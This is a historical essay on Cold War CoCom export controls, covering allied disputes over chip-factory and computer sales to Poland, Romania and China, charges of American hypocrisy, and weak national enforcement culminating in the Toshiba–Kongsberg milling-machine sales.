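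In February 1971 Kissinger advised Nixon to keep objecting to the French factory sale "at this time". The security arguments seemed, on balance, to count against it, and France had not been cooperative enough, especially over Southeast Asia, to deserve approval on political grounds. Nixon followed the advice in March, though the United States might have decided differently if France had been more cooperative.

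Britain brought its own proposal to CoCom that year, on behalf of the electronics company Ferranti, and the United States objected to it too. British experts failed to change American minds. In December the French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, raised the French plan at a summit in the Azores, and the British asked Nixon at a meeting in Bermuda to reconsider the Ferranti proposal.

By then the arguments were about much more than technology. A staff note in *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe* (Kissinger and Sonnenfeldt, 1972) reports the British warning that the company might have to close plants in Lancashire, a county that mattered to the governing Conservatives. The note also mentions a suspicion that the United States really wanted to hold back European competitors, and points out that Nixon would be favouring one ally over the other if he approved only one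 of the sales.

### The choice in March 1972

In early March, Nathaniel Samuels, the acting chairman of a committee of under secretaries, reported to Nixon on the cases. His report, *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*, valued the French exports at $7–8 million and the British at $6 million. Each project combined equipment with technical help, and either could take Poland from pilot production to mass production. The stated purpose was to make circuits for television sets, desk calculators and small computers. The British technology was slightly more advanced, but not by enough to justify treating the two cases differently.

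The military worry was that the help would let the Soviet bloc mass-produce integrated circuits. Soviet and Eastern European laboratories could already make small numbers but had failed at mass production, and Samuels put them at least five years behind the United States. The circuits were small and reliable enough for guidance and communications equipment that had to work in extreme conditions, and Samuels credited them with much of the superior quality of American strategic weapons. The help might also enable Poland to move on to more advanced circuits.

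Britain and France replied that Poland would reach mass production on its own within several years. They thought it better to help on controlled terms than to push Poland into closer cooperation with the Soviet Union. But even by their own estimate, the sales would save Poland several years, which was about as long a delay as an embargo could realistically achieve. Britain and France also cited the financial difficulties of Ferranti and the French firm, Thomson-CSF. This did little to persuade Samuels, because the Polish orders were small compared with either firm's turnover.

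Both refusing and giving in looked dangerous for CoCom. France said it had to sign a contract by 31 March, and it had gone ahead with some earlier projects without CoCom's approval. Samuels thought it might do so again, or retaliate against imports of American electronics. The British had implied that they too might issue a licence in violation of CoCom. But if the United States gave in, smaller members might notice that political pressure had worked and ask for their own concessions.

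Samuels therefore set out an argument for refusing even if Britain and France then defied the refusal. CoCom had survived violations before, and a breach would leave the American standard in place for everyone else, whereas approval would lower it.

The State and Defense Departments were still divided. State wanted to approve the technology for both Poland and Romania, up to the level of the British and French proposals. In return, the two buyers would promise not to pass on the technology, not to export the circuits to other communist countries without permission, and to use them only for peaceful purposes. Britain and France would have to agree to keep denying circuit factories to the rest of the communist world. Defense recommended refusal because it did not want to rely on other governments' assurances.

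The Commerce Department also opposed selling the means of making circuits, but suggested allowing more sales of finished circuits for civilian use. Suppliers can cut off a country that imports its circuits much more easily than one with its own factory. The suggestion would have suited American firms too, which were competitive in finished circuits. One firm had applied to sell Bulgaria $10.5 million of circuits for desk calculators.

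### Approval and the missing assurances

Nixon lifted the objection to the sale on 29 March, two days before the French deadline. Kissinger (1972), in *Letter From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told Schumann that the sale should not become final until Poland had given the three promises the State Department had proposed. The department had also proposed requiring France to help deny the technology to other communist countries, but the United States now only hoped for that help.

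Heath wrote back on 30 March that it would be difficult to get Poland to promise not to re-export the circuits, and he ignored Nixon's hope that Britain would keep opposing such factories elsewhere. Sonnenfeldt wanted the reply to express American irritation at British "pressure tactics" and to make Britain at least try again. Nixon (1972), in *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath*, answered much more mildly that CoCom should now deal with the assurances. The United States had already withdrawn its objection, so it had little left to bargain with.

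None of these letters records whether Poland gave the assurances or what Britain and France delivered. Samuels had thought Poland might choose only one of the two projects for lack of money, so the approvals do not mean that it got two production lines.

Nixon had also ordered a review of CoCom, and the departments disagreed about that too. Johnson (1973), in *Study of the COCOM System*, reported that the Defense Department wanted a campaign to convince people at home and abroad that export controls saved money on defence. State and Commerce wanted to reduce the embargo to what the United States could justify strategically. Defense objected that members had just cut the list sharply and that such cuts did not appease the allies. In the resulting directive, *COCOM*, Kissinger (1973) told officials to seek a list that other members would support while keeping controls on strategically significant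 items.

The fear that approving the Polish sales would undo controls on chip-making seems to have been exaggerated, at least with respect to American policy. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the speed limit for computers that firms could sell to communist countries under a simplified procedure from 8 to 32 million bits a second. But it kept restrictions on the means to design and produce computers and electronic components, which was close to the distinction the Commerce Department had made in 1972. In December 1976 the Council on International Economic Policy, a White House body, wrote that this policy ruled out exports of integrated circuit equipment to the Soviet Union. The council's account is little evidence of what other CoCom countries shipped. The council was also worried about Soviet efforts to obtain the technology covertly.

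The same concern affected an American sale to Poland. In February 1975, presumably in reply to a question from Paris, the State Department's *Cyber 72 Computer to Poland* (1975) explained to the US mission there why a drum plotter, a machine that draws on paper, was not accurate enough to be directly useful for making masks. Masks are the stencils that manufacturers use to print circuits.

### France's project in Romania

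France avoided a dispute in CoCom over Romania by refusing to submit its project to the committee. In 1969 it told the United States that it planned to help Romania produce the IRIS-50 computer and the integrated circuits for it. By early 1972 the French had set up a production line. France did submit the Polish circuits to CoCom, and it took 21 months to get American consent.

France could keep its own project out of the committee, but the Romanian factory still needed equipment from other countries, and France could not keep those sales out. Romania tried to buy $200,000 worth of circuit-testing equipment from the United States, and the Commerce Department rejected the export in 1971. According to Samuels, the United States also objected when other CoCom members wanted to sell equipment that seemed to be for the same factory.

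The Polish dispute made an American sale to Romania harder. Officials thought Romania less likely than Poland to leak the technology to Moscow, but the State and Defense departments argued that the United States could not export this kind of technology while rejecting the British sale to Poland. An American exporter was therefore losing an order partly because Washington wanted to treat British and American sales consistently.

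### Computers for China

The Polish case looks like a contest between American caution and allied pressure. Gong argues that in sales to China, rival exporters also used CoCom to work together to relax the controls. Each government could block the others' exceptions, so each had a reason to let the others' sales through.

In December 1971 Japan proposed abolishing CoCom's separate China Committee. Canada supported the idea, and the other members agreed within weeks. In November 1978 West Germany asked to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities. Japan was competing for the same market and was reluctant to approve the sale, but it did so because it could find no compelling reason to object.

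Exporting countries achieved much less by cooperating when the United States was unwilling to relax controls. Japan opposed stricter computer controls for China in October 1968, and Britain proposed looser ones the following month, but American objections blocked relaxation. In 1972 a Japanese company suggested that the prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, take computers to China as gifts on his first official visit. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

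Washington removed its own special restrictions on computers for China only in March 1974. Dai (2010), in *US Trade Liberalization Policy and China's "Reform and Opening"*, treats such relaxation as part of Nixon's strategy of détente, and therefore more as an American decision than as a concession won by the allies. The two explanations are compatible, because Nixon wanted better relations with China and officials also argued that looser controls would remove a source of friction with Japan and Britain.

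In 1974 Control Data's French subsidiary won a contract to sell China a Cyber 172, a computer for analysing oil surveys, after its Canadian sister company had negotiated for the same business. The French application reached the American government in May 1975, and by September France was pressing for a decision. The main obstacle was China's refusal to accept inspectors, because American officials wanted to make sure that the machine was used only for oil exploration.

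The State Department dropped its demand for a formal statement about the user and accepted a letter containing most of the same information. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set further conditions, including at least three years of restricted use, which the buyer was certain to refuse. Control Data then proposed a service agreement under which a technician would work at the site for eighteen months and might visit afterwards. China agreed in principle but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer. A technician could notice some kinds of misuse, and a service agreement was easier for China to accept than an inspection.

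On 20 October 1976 the United States approved the licence and withdrew its objection in CoCom. Control Data delivered the machine in September 1979. The company, the American government and the Chinese buyer worked out most of the details of the compromise before CoCom approved it.

The computer's narrow use also helped. The year before, Washington had refused to let an American company sell China the Burroughs B-7700. That computer had many possible uses, so officials wanted stricter safeguards, which China would not accept. The United States was obstructing an American exporter as well as a French one.

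American policy changed much more after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 1980 the United States proposed that CoCom treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, an idea Belgium had already raised informally. Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed. The French delegate wanted more discussion, but asked the United States to approve three licences for China that American reservations were still holding up. Some of the caution now came from other members. Japan asked for careful safeguards, while Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should receive the same treatment.

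Gong's argument therefore fits the end of the period better than the beginning. By 1980 the United States was helping to lead the relaxation, whereas in 1968 its objection had blocked computer sales that its allies wanted to make. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study based on British archives, describes British companies and officials as working within the American-led system while straining against its restrictions, and says the United States typically tried to deny its allies' exceptions. That is too strong for the 1970s, when the members refused only a small percentage of requests, but it fairly describes how the large disputed sales began.

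### How governments got objections lifted

| Sale | Who objected | What changed the outcome | Outside the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL computers for Serpukhov | United States | Conditions on peaceful use | Heath appealed to Nixon, and officials worked out terms |
| Circuit production in Poland | United States | Allied pressure, with a request for Polish assurances | Britain and France appealed at summits and by letter |
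| Circuit production in Romania | Nobody in CoCom, because France did not submit it | France went ahead | The United States objected to equipment for the factory |
| Cyber 172 for China | United States | A technician on site | Control Data negotiated with Washington and the buyer |
| IBM 370/138 for China | Japan, with West German support | The United States let Japan make the request | IBM Japan asked the Japanese government to apply |

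Safeguards played a larger part in the computer sales than in the sale of chip-making equipment to Poland. A technician can visit a computer at a known laboratory or oil survey centre. A chip factory produces thousands of small parts that its owner can send anywhere, so a promise about their use is much harder to check. Nixon nevertheless dropped the US objection to the Polish sale without first securing the assurances, probably because two important allies were threatening to sell anyway.

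A year after Nixon refused the French proposal, the technology still posed a risk and the Defense Department still opposed the sale. But refusing had become politically harder, because Britain now wanted a similar sale and France had set a deadline. The same threat from Denmark or Portugal would have carried less weight, which is why Samuels worried about what smaller members would conclude.

Sometimes the United States objected to a sale mainly as a formality. Heath wrote to Nixon about selling Rolls-Royce Spey aircraft engines to China. *Memorandum From the President's National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon* recommended talks between British and American experts. In 1973 Sonnenfeldt advised that the American delegation in CoCom express only "low key opposition", although the committee's rules blocked the sale.

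In February 1979 the State Department made direct bargaining its policy for sensitive sales to China. Allies were to approach the United States "bilaterally at the highest political level" and avoid discussing any special arrangement in CoCom or NATO. The Japanese government complained that countries such as the United States and Britain were putting their diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures. It decided to accept the preferential treatment of China calmly, while still urging the others to follow the rules.

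## Were the charges of hypocrisy and commercial motive justified?

European officials often accused the United States of hypocrisy in CoCom. Some complained that Washington demanded strictness from its allies while seeking exceptions for its own firms, and the evidence supports this complaint in at least one case. Others suspected that Washington objected to allied sales so that American companies could win the orders. This suspicion was widespread, but none of the well-known cases proves it.

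### What each complaint claims

To show a double standard, a critic would need to find an ally's sale that the United States opposed and a similar American sale for which it sought approval. The product, buyer and intended use would have to match closely enough that no remaining difference mattered for security. The two decisions would also have to be close in time, because officials can honestly change their minds about a technology as it ages.

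The charge of commercial motive is harder to establish. It requires showing that the United States objected to a sale or delayed it, that an American company stood to gain, and that this gain was a reason for the objection. Almost any refusal helps some competitor, so the gain alone proves very little. Internal papers could show the motive, as could a pattern of the United States objecting mainly to sales that American firms also wanted, then asking to make those sales itself. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that tests for this pattern.

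The large number of American exception requests proves neither charge, since it does not show which allied sales the United States opposed or why. The National Academies panel found that many people abroad saw the large number as an effort to get into the market first, while people in the United States saw it as evidence that American companies followed the rules more strictly than their competitors.

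### What allied officials said in 1979

The Office of Technology Assessment collected the views of officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan for *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. It called the results impressionistic and did not attempt a statistical sample, but it found the answers uniform enough to treat as widely shared opinions. These opinions about American motives are not evidence of what the motives were.

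The Germans mostly complained that American policy was unpredictable. They thought the agencies in Washington were uncoordinated and their criteria unclear, and they did not want the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union to decide whether a German company got a re-export licence. They still considered CoCom necessary, and some thought that without it the Japanese would be less careful about selling strategic technology to Eastern Europe.

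French officials were more suspicious, and most of them believed that commercial rivalry strongly influenced CoCom's decisions. One described the attitude of a country that lacked a product as "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too." Their example was a member blocking a Japanese export, so they were accusing CoCom's members in general. Their theory also fits the United States rather badly, because it predicts that countries with less advanced products will block exports from those with more advanced ones, and the United States was usually ahead in computers.

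The French had a more specific grievance about re-export licences. They said American multinationals could sell to communist countries through European subsidiaries, using European credit and avoiding the stricter American controls, while Washington could delay French exports that contained American technology. Subsidiaries did make such sales, but they did not always escape American review, as the long wait over the Cyber 172 had shown.

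The study reports no similar accusation from Japan. It suggests only that the Japanese might later come to see American objections as a way of protecting American markets, especially for large computers. CoCom was also useful to the Japanese government, which could cite the list to refuse if China pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of clear strategic value.

### A laser for the Zil factory

The best evidence of a double standard comes from an American audit, GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983). In 1978 the US government approved, subject to CoCom's agreement, an American company's sale of a carbon dioxide laser with welding equipment to the Zil vehicle factory in the Soviet Union. Another member objected. The United States had recently objected to that member's request to export the same type of equipment to the same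 factory. After the other member's objection, the United States withdrew its own request.

The two sales match in product, buyer and timing, and GAO gives no security reason for treating them differently. This does not prove that anyone in Washington meant to favour the American firm, because several departments were involved and the officials who approved the American laser may not have considered the earlier objection. The ally had no way of knowing whether the unequal treatment was deliberate, and its exporter would have been treated unfairly in either case.

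The Defense Department next decided that the laser could go to Zil without its welding and cutting accessories. The company changed its application and received licences for two lasers in the summer of 1979. GAO noticed that welding accessories could go to Eastern bloc countries without a licence, so Zil might have obtained the complete equipment anyway. The government revoked both licences in June 1980, after the company had shipped one laser.

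GAO also examined a sale of machines for making precision ball bearings, which is harder to judge. The United States had recently tried and failed to bring such equipment under CoCom's controls. In 1972 a committee of US officials unanimously recommended refusing an American company licences to sell the machines to the Soviet Union. Four months later the government approved the licences, after a technician compared American and Swiss grinding machines and found them equally good.

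An ally that had just heard the American case for controlling these machines could reasonably have been annoyed. But the ally's own firms had remained free to sell them, because the other members had not accepted the control. If the United States had refused the sale, the order would probably have gone to Switzerland or another supplier. The United States stopped holding back its own company after failing to persuade its allies, so it did not make a sale that it had forbidden to them.

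American officials also blocked sales by American companies while allies were seeking similar ones, as they did with the Burroughs computer for China. The laser case therefore shows that the United States applied a double standard at least once, but not that it generally favoured its own exporters.

### The TASS computer

TASS, the Soviet state news agency, wanted a computer network to handle its messages and those of foreign news agencies during the 1980 Moscow Olympics. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* (Allen, 1978) reported in July 1978 that the Soviet Union had chosen the American company Sperry Univac over IBM and Burroughs. American officials had at first told companies that they would not approve such a network, because experience with it might help the Soviet Union build military communications. By July the trade press expected them to allow it with safeguards.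 CoCom would then have had to approve it too.

President Carter cancelled the sale later that month in response to the sentencing of Soviet dissidents. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* quoted a senior American official who doubted that Moscow would free anyone over "a computer that they could buy from the French". Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought that Soviet dependence on American technology could win political concessions, but the commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, expected that refusing the sale would damage American business without helping the dissidents.

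In April 1979 Carter reversed the decision, but a French firm eventually won the contract. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that cases like this led to accusations that the United States delayed a licence until foreign companies had given up on the order and then granted it.

The outcome makes that explanation hard to believe. Sperry Univac had already beaten its competitors, so a government that wanted it to have the order could have approved the licence. Instead, the refusal gave foreign firms nine months to make a better offer. French officials criticised the refusal even though a French company profited from it.

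The sale Carter refused was an American one, so the case does not show a double standard either. But he did use a control designed for national security to protest against Soviet treatment of dissidents. German officials cited the refusal and its reversal with some bewilderment, and their complaint about inconsistency was much better founded than the suspicion that Washington had been trying to win the order.

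### The pipe embargo of 1962

The Soviet Union needed large-diameter steel pipe from the West for a pipeline it was building to carry oil from the Volga and Ural regions to Eastern Europe. In 1961 the United States proposed an embargo on such pipe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom. The resulting decision was therefore not a CoCom veto, but many Europeans remembered it when they discussed American motives in CoCom.

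German steel companies lost the most. Three of them signed contracts for 163,000 tons of pipe in October 1962, according to The Spectator's *Steel Embargo* (1963). The NATO Council recommended an embargo at a secret meeting the next month. Most governments informally told their steelmakers what the Americans wanted, but West Germany issued a binding order that its parliament could overturn within three months.

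A majority in the Bundestag wanted to overturn the ban. President Kennedy wrote to the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and an American diplomat called on the leader of the Free Democrats, the smaller party in the government, but the party refused to change its position. Adenauer's Christian Democrats then boycotted the vote. The motion against the ban won by 244 votes to one, as *Adenauer Evades Bundestag Defeat* reported, but the number voting was five short of a quorum. The official record, the Deutscher Bundestag's *68. Sitzung* (1963), ends with the finding that the chamber could not take a decision, and the ban came into force.

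People in Germany said openly that the real purpose of the pipe embargo was to keep cheap Soviet oil out of Western Europe. This differed from the usual complaint in that the supposed winners were oil companies rather than American pipe manufacturers.

The oil companies had a strong interest in the matter. Cantoni's *Breach of Faith?* (2015) explains that Soviet oil production more than tripled between 1955 and 1965, when the large Western companies already feared overproduction. In 1960 the Italian state company ENI agreed to take 12 million tons of Soviet oil over four years in exchange for goods that included pipe. Standard Oil of New Jersey published a warning about communist trade in January 1962. The National Petroleum Council, which advised the US Interior Department, published *Impact of Oil Exports from the Soviet Bloc* (1962) that October, a few weeks before the NATO decision. A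 US Senate hearing then cited the council's findings and called oil probably the most critical Soviet export.

However, the council's report cannot have started the embargo campaign, because the United States had proposed the embargo the year before. Oil companies may have pressed for it earlier, but Britain's behaviour suggests that their interests did not decide the matter. According to *Whatʼs in a pipe?*, a study of the NATO dispute, the pipeline seemed to threaten British and French oil companies as well as American ones. Britain had also embargoed Soviet oil in 1959, yet it was the strongest opponent of the pipe embargo.

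A secret American paper, *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, gives other reasons for denying the Soviet Union pipe. Thompson argued that transport was probably the weakest part of the Soviet military system, and that a pipeline to Central Europe would simplify the army's supplies and free railway wagons for other uses. Oil exports also earned foreign currency that the Soviet Union could spend on imports of military value. Making its own pipe would force it to take resources from elsewhere, even if it eventually finished the line.

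Thompson did not mention the oil companies, even in a secret paper that admitted the wisdom of the original decision was "debatable". This is some evidence against a commercial motive, but Thompson was defending the decision after the government had made it, and was only one of the officials concerned. The motives are also hard to separate, because reducing Soviet oil sales in Western Europe would both weaken the Soviet Union, by cutting its foreign currency earnings, and help Western oil companies such as Standard Oil.

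American officials sometimes valued an embargo as a symbol. The political scientist Angela Stent quotes Walt Rostow, a State Department planner, as writing in 1963 that refusing trade had become "an important symbol of our cold war resolve and purpose". Someone who thought this way might support a pipe embargo even if it had little effect on the pipeline.

The embargo seems to have had little effect. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* says it delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. The United States could not stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe.

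Secrecy made the quarrel worse because neither parliament could check the two governments' accounts against the text of the NATO decision. On 8 April 1963, Edward Heath, then a British minister, refused to publish the decision or any government's reservations (Hansard, 1963). The Germans believed that Britain had agreed to the embargo and was now trying to take their contracts. In the Commons on 29 May, Cyril Osborne accused West Germany of playing "dog in the manger" by trying to stop British sales (Hansard, 1963). Heath insisted that Britain had explained its position to the Germans before and after the decision.

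### The Kaliningrad reactor

In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union agreed on the economic terms of a $600 million nuclear power station at Kaliningrad. The German company Kraftwerkunion would build it, and the Soviet Union would send electricity to West Germany in return. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975. Their stated reason was that the Soviet Union had never agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites. The United States also raised doubts about selling nuclear technology to the Soviet Union, and West Germany answered that the Soviets already had it.

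The Germans also feared that Washington might try to stop the sale by cutting off the enriched uranium they imported from the United States. In March 1976 the German government announced that it had abandoned the project. Officially, Germany and the buyer had failed to agree about supplying electricity from the plant to West Berlin, but many people suspected that the American objection was the real cause. The German officials and businessmen whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed disagreed about whether CoCom had finally approved the sale.

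Some suspected that the United States wanted to protect Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer. Westinghouse had beaten Kraftwerkunion to orders in Spain and Yugoslavia and was reportedly interested in the Soviet project too. It could have gained if its rival was kept from building a large plant that would impress other customers. But if CoCom refused reactors to the Soviet Union because there were no inspections, Westinghouse would have had trouble selling one there too. There is no sign that the United States later asked to make the sale itself without better arrangements for inspection, which would have made the suspicion much stronger. Protecting Westinghouse also does not convincingly explain why Britain objected.

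### What is known about American motives

The 1987 National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially during its visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States used the exceptions process to gain an unfair commercial advantage. It found none. This is fairly strong evidence that the practice was not common, because foreign officials and companies with good examples would have had every reason to mention them. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because the panel's account does not mention a search of American government files, where evidence of a commercial motive would most likely be found.

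By the late 1970s, Europeans were becoming more willing to blame American delays on complicated procedures, which fits what auditors found about the reviews in Washington. But bureaucracy explains delays better than refusals, because a government can take months over a request without wanting to stop the sale, while it usually objects deliberately.

Commercial arguments entered some of those decisions. In the dispute over chip factories for Poland, the Commerce Department objected partly on the grounds of fairness to American producers. That was a commercial reason for opposing an ally's sale, although asking for equal treatment is different from trying to win the order.

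Political motives are much better documented than commercial ones. GAO found that President Nixon refused three times to let an American company sell gear-cutting machines to Soviet vehicle factories before approving the sale in May 1971. CoCom did not embargo the machines, and companies in other countries could supply similar ones. Officials discussed using the licences to obtain Soviet help over American prisoners in Vietnam. If the United States would risk an American company's order for a diplomatic purpose, allies were right to doubt that its controls were always about military technology, but they had less evidence for assuming that the hidden purpose was commercial.

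Allied companies sometimes profited from this strictness, as the French did in the TASS case. Gong reports that by August 1975 Japanese, French and Danish firms had contracts to sell China equipment for offshore oil work, while American companies had made little progress. American controls only partly explained this. China also preferred to buy from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, and in 1973 it had turned down a cheaper American offer for steel mills for that reason.

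American companies also complained that allied governments interpreted the rules generously and let their own firms evade them. The Office of Technology Assessment's study of national policies supported the first claim, finding that the main allies' controls were more liberal and flexible than the American ones. Evasion was harder to prove. Executives often cited the sale of French chip technology to Poland, but the United States had withdrawn its objection to that sale. Government officials privately shared some of the companies' suspicions but treated evidence of violations as too sensitive to release.

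### Why unproved suspicion did harm

An ally did not need proof of a commercial motive to start ignoring American objections. Suppose that refusing a sale costs a government 10 units of business but prevents damage worth 15 if the American security warning is sound. A government that cannot check the warning should refuse the sale only if it thinks the warning is more than two-thirds likely to be sound. The expected benefit of refusing is 12 if that likelihood is 80%, but only 9 if it is 60%, in which case the government should let its exporter go ahead. A moderate loss of trust can therefore change the decision even when the warning is true.

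The smaller members were the most exposed to this problem because they had few experts of their own. They could more easily accept an American technical judgement if they believed that the Americans had no commercial interest in the order.

A government that cooperated also had to defend the decision at home. After the pipe embargo, German companies could say that their government had obeyed Washington while competitors elsewhere remained free to sell. Thompson warned that pressure on Germany, Italy and Japan would probably not work a second time if Britain broke the embargo. Seventeen years later, Western Europeans still cited the case as an example of American hypocrisy and of controls that did not work.

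Suspicion could also make governments less willing to share information. Some Europeans argued that CoCom's procedure allowed members to spy on each other's business, because competitors could learn from an exception request who was buying what. A government with this fear had a reason to submit fewer requests, or to leave out details that the others needed to judge them. According to GAO, one delegation had always refused to give the brand names and model numbers of equipment that its companies wanted to export. Officials in Washington could not tell whether it was protecting the companies' commercial secrets or hiding their unauthorized re-exports of American machines.

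## Why enforcement by each member was weak

Officials in Washington could not settle such doubts, because no CoCom member could inspect another's licensing files or question its companies. The committee in Paris could not do so either and, as Raanan explains, did not police its members or investigate breaches. In one of its subcommittees, officials compared national procedures and exchanged news about smugglers' methods. Enforcement was left to each country's licensing office, customs service, police and courts, and CoCom could not punish a government that neglected it.

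Controlled goods could get through in four ways:

| Failure | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Defiance | A government allowed a sale that it knew needed CoCom's agreement | Pressure from the other members |
| Loose reading | A government decided that the list did not cover the product | Clearer definitions and records of past decisions |
| Incapacity | A government lacked the law or the staff to control its companies | New laws and more staff |
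| Deception | A company lied to its own government | Inspections, informers and heavy penalties |

Outsiders often could not tell whether a member was defying the controls or interpreting them loosely. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied for a licence to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry. It later changed its mind because France could supply similar presses, and it took the case to CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, reports that French firms had already exported such presses without CoCom's approval. But France never admitted this, so the other members refused the American request. (The refusal probably came after 1977, since the figures for 1974 to 1977 list no refused American requests.) Wrubel treats the French exports as disregard for the controls, though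 French officials may have thought that the presses fell outside the list's definition.

A Japanese sale of a floating dock is an even less clear case. The dock cost $48.6 million, could lift 80,000 tons and was the largest in the Soviet Union. Japan's Defense Agency warned that it had military uses, but the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) let the export licence stand. Wrubel says MITI ignored CoCom's restrictions, but Wrubel's source for the sale dates from 1980, and CoCom's members added large floating docks to the list only in the review that ended in 1984. MITI may have read an older definition generously, or it may have broken no rule.

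### Late reports and few checks

Members were supposed to report their administrative exceptions every month. In 1979, GAO found that only the larger participants had sent any reports since 1972. All of these countries were more than a year behind, with an average delay of 18 months and a delay of 30 months for one country. Such sales came to about $100 million a year, so at any one time the other members had yet to receive reports on roughly $150 million of them.

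Because reports came late, the other members might discover that a government had read the list loosely only after the buyer had had the machine for a year or more, though lateness alone does not prove that a government licensed anything improper. GAO found that American officials gave the reports that did arrive only a cursory look, and it found no sign that they had ever used one to question another government. The United States had proposed abolishing the reports, provided that the technology behind the items stayed under control.

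Sales to countries outside CoCom were harder to track. If a French firm sold a controlled machine to an Austrian one, France could ask for an *import certificate*, in which the Austrian government confirmed that the buyer would not re-export the machine without permission. A second document confirmed delivery. In 1987 the National Academies found only a handful of non-member countries from which every CoCom member requested these documents. Few members investigated Western buyers before granting a licence or checked on the goods afterwards, and few kept a formal list of companies barred from receiving exports. The Academies' panel called surveillance of sales to non-members the weakest link in the system.

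CoCom's members tried to strengthen the system by asking other governments to adopt import certificates, control re-exports and exports of their own products, and help with checks and investigations. Switzerland and Finland cooperated enough to receive most of the licensing privileges that the United States offered in return. But according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), CoCom as a whole offered no economic reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. Most members rarely restricted sales of controlled industrial goods to countries that were not proscribed, and many had too few licensing staff to tell reliable destinations from risky ones. In 1990, British officials complained to a visiting delegation that other members, which they did not name, were letting buyers re-export controlled technology.

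### Gaps in the law and in staffing

For 18 years, Japan enforced CoCom's controls although a court had ruled that its government had no legal power to do so. In 1969 the organisers of an industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export nearly 3,000 items. MITI refused 19 of them because of CoCom, and the organisers sued. The government argued that departing from CoCom's rules would damage relations with the United States and might bring economic retaliation. The Tokyo District Court ruled that Japanese law allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons, and that indirect economic effects were not enough to justify a political or strategic restriction. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed Japan's controls around 1990, reports that MITI went on refusing licences and that exporters rarely challenged it. The controls worked as long as companies cooperated,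 but a company that challenged a refusal had a strong case.

Other countries' laws were weak on know-how. A company can teach a customer to make a product by sending drawings, training visitors or talking on the telephone, without a customs officer seeing any of it. CoCom's members agreed in 1985 to work on this, but in 1990 French industrialists told the National Academies that France still controlled only physical goods, not technical data. If so, a French firm barred from shipping a machine could still legally have sent the buyer the design. The gap mattered more over time because, according to Wrubel, the Soviet Union was becoming more interested in learning to make Western products than in obtaining them.

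Staffing varied widely among members. Wrubel counts six licensing officials in Norway and 620 people working on licensing, inspection and enforcement in the United States. Counts for Japan in early 1987 range from about ten to forty. If forty people handled 200,000 applications a year, each would have handled about twenty every working day.

Very few applications were for exports to communist countries, which made the workload more manageable. In 1989, Japan received about 320,000 applications to export controlled goods, of which only about 2,000 were for those countries. Officials could have examined these closely and spent little time on the rest, though this would have made it easier to smuggle goods through third countries. The most notorious false application of the 1980s was for a direct sale to the Soviet Union, so it was among those that any licensing office should have checked first.

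### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

In the mid-1970s Soviet buyers asked Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, for advanced milling machines, which cut metal into complicated shapes. The company refused, and a French rival apparently took the order. When Soviet officials dropped new hints in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* took this account from an investigation by a New York law firm that Toshiba had hired.

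Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Toshiba Machine through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Toshiba Machine sold the machines through its usual broker, the large trading house C. Itoh, to avoid making Japanese officials suspicious. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied both the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing and making propellers. The companies and Tekmashimport negotiated five contracts in 1981, two of which were only to pay Wako Koeki's fees.

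The details in the table come from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). An axis is a direction in which a machine can move its cutting tool or the metal. A propeller blade curves in several directions at once, so a machine needs many axes to shape it accurately.

| Date | What Toshiba Machine sold | Price | What it told MITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Four milling machines with nine axes | $17.4 million | They were a simpler model for a civilian electricity company in Leningrad |
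| April 1983 | Four milling machines with five axes | $10.7 million | They were drilling machines |

CoCom's members did not allow the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied for a licence to export a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110. The machines it shipped instead were two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes each and could make propellers nine metres across. No inspector questioned the application or noticed the switch, even though the TDP 70/110 did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg similarly told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computer was for a less advanced machine.

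To keep up the pretence in its own factory, Toshiba Machine showed visiting Soviet engineers only the machines' simple functions during working hours and demonstrated the rest after everyone else had gone home. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the first four machines. Two were in place in Leningrad by December 1983, and the second set was working by late 1984.

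Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the sales came to light. The Japanese officials said that in December 1985 Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid for silence, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. The Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true. CoCom had no investigators to send, and MITI's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The truth came out only when police questioned the staff, after press reports in the spring of 1987.

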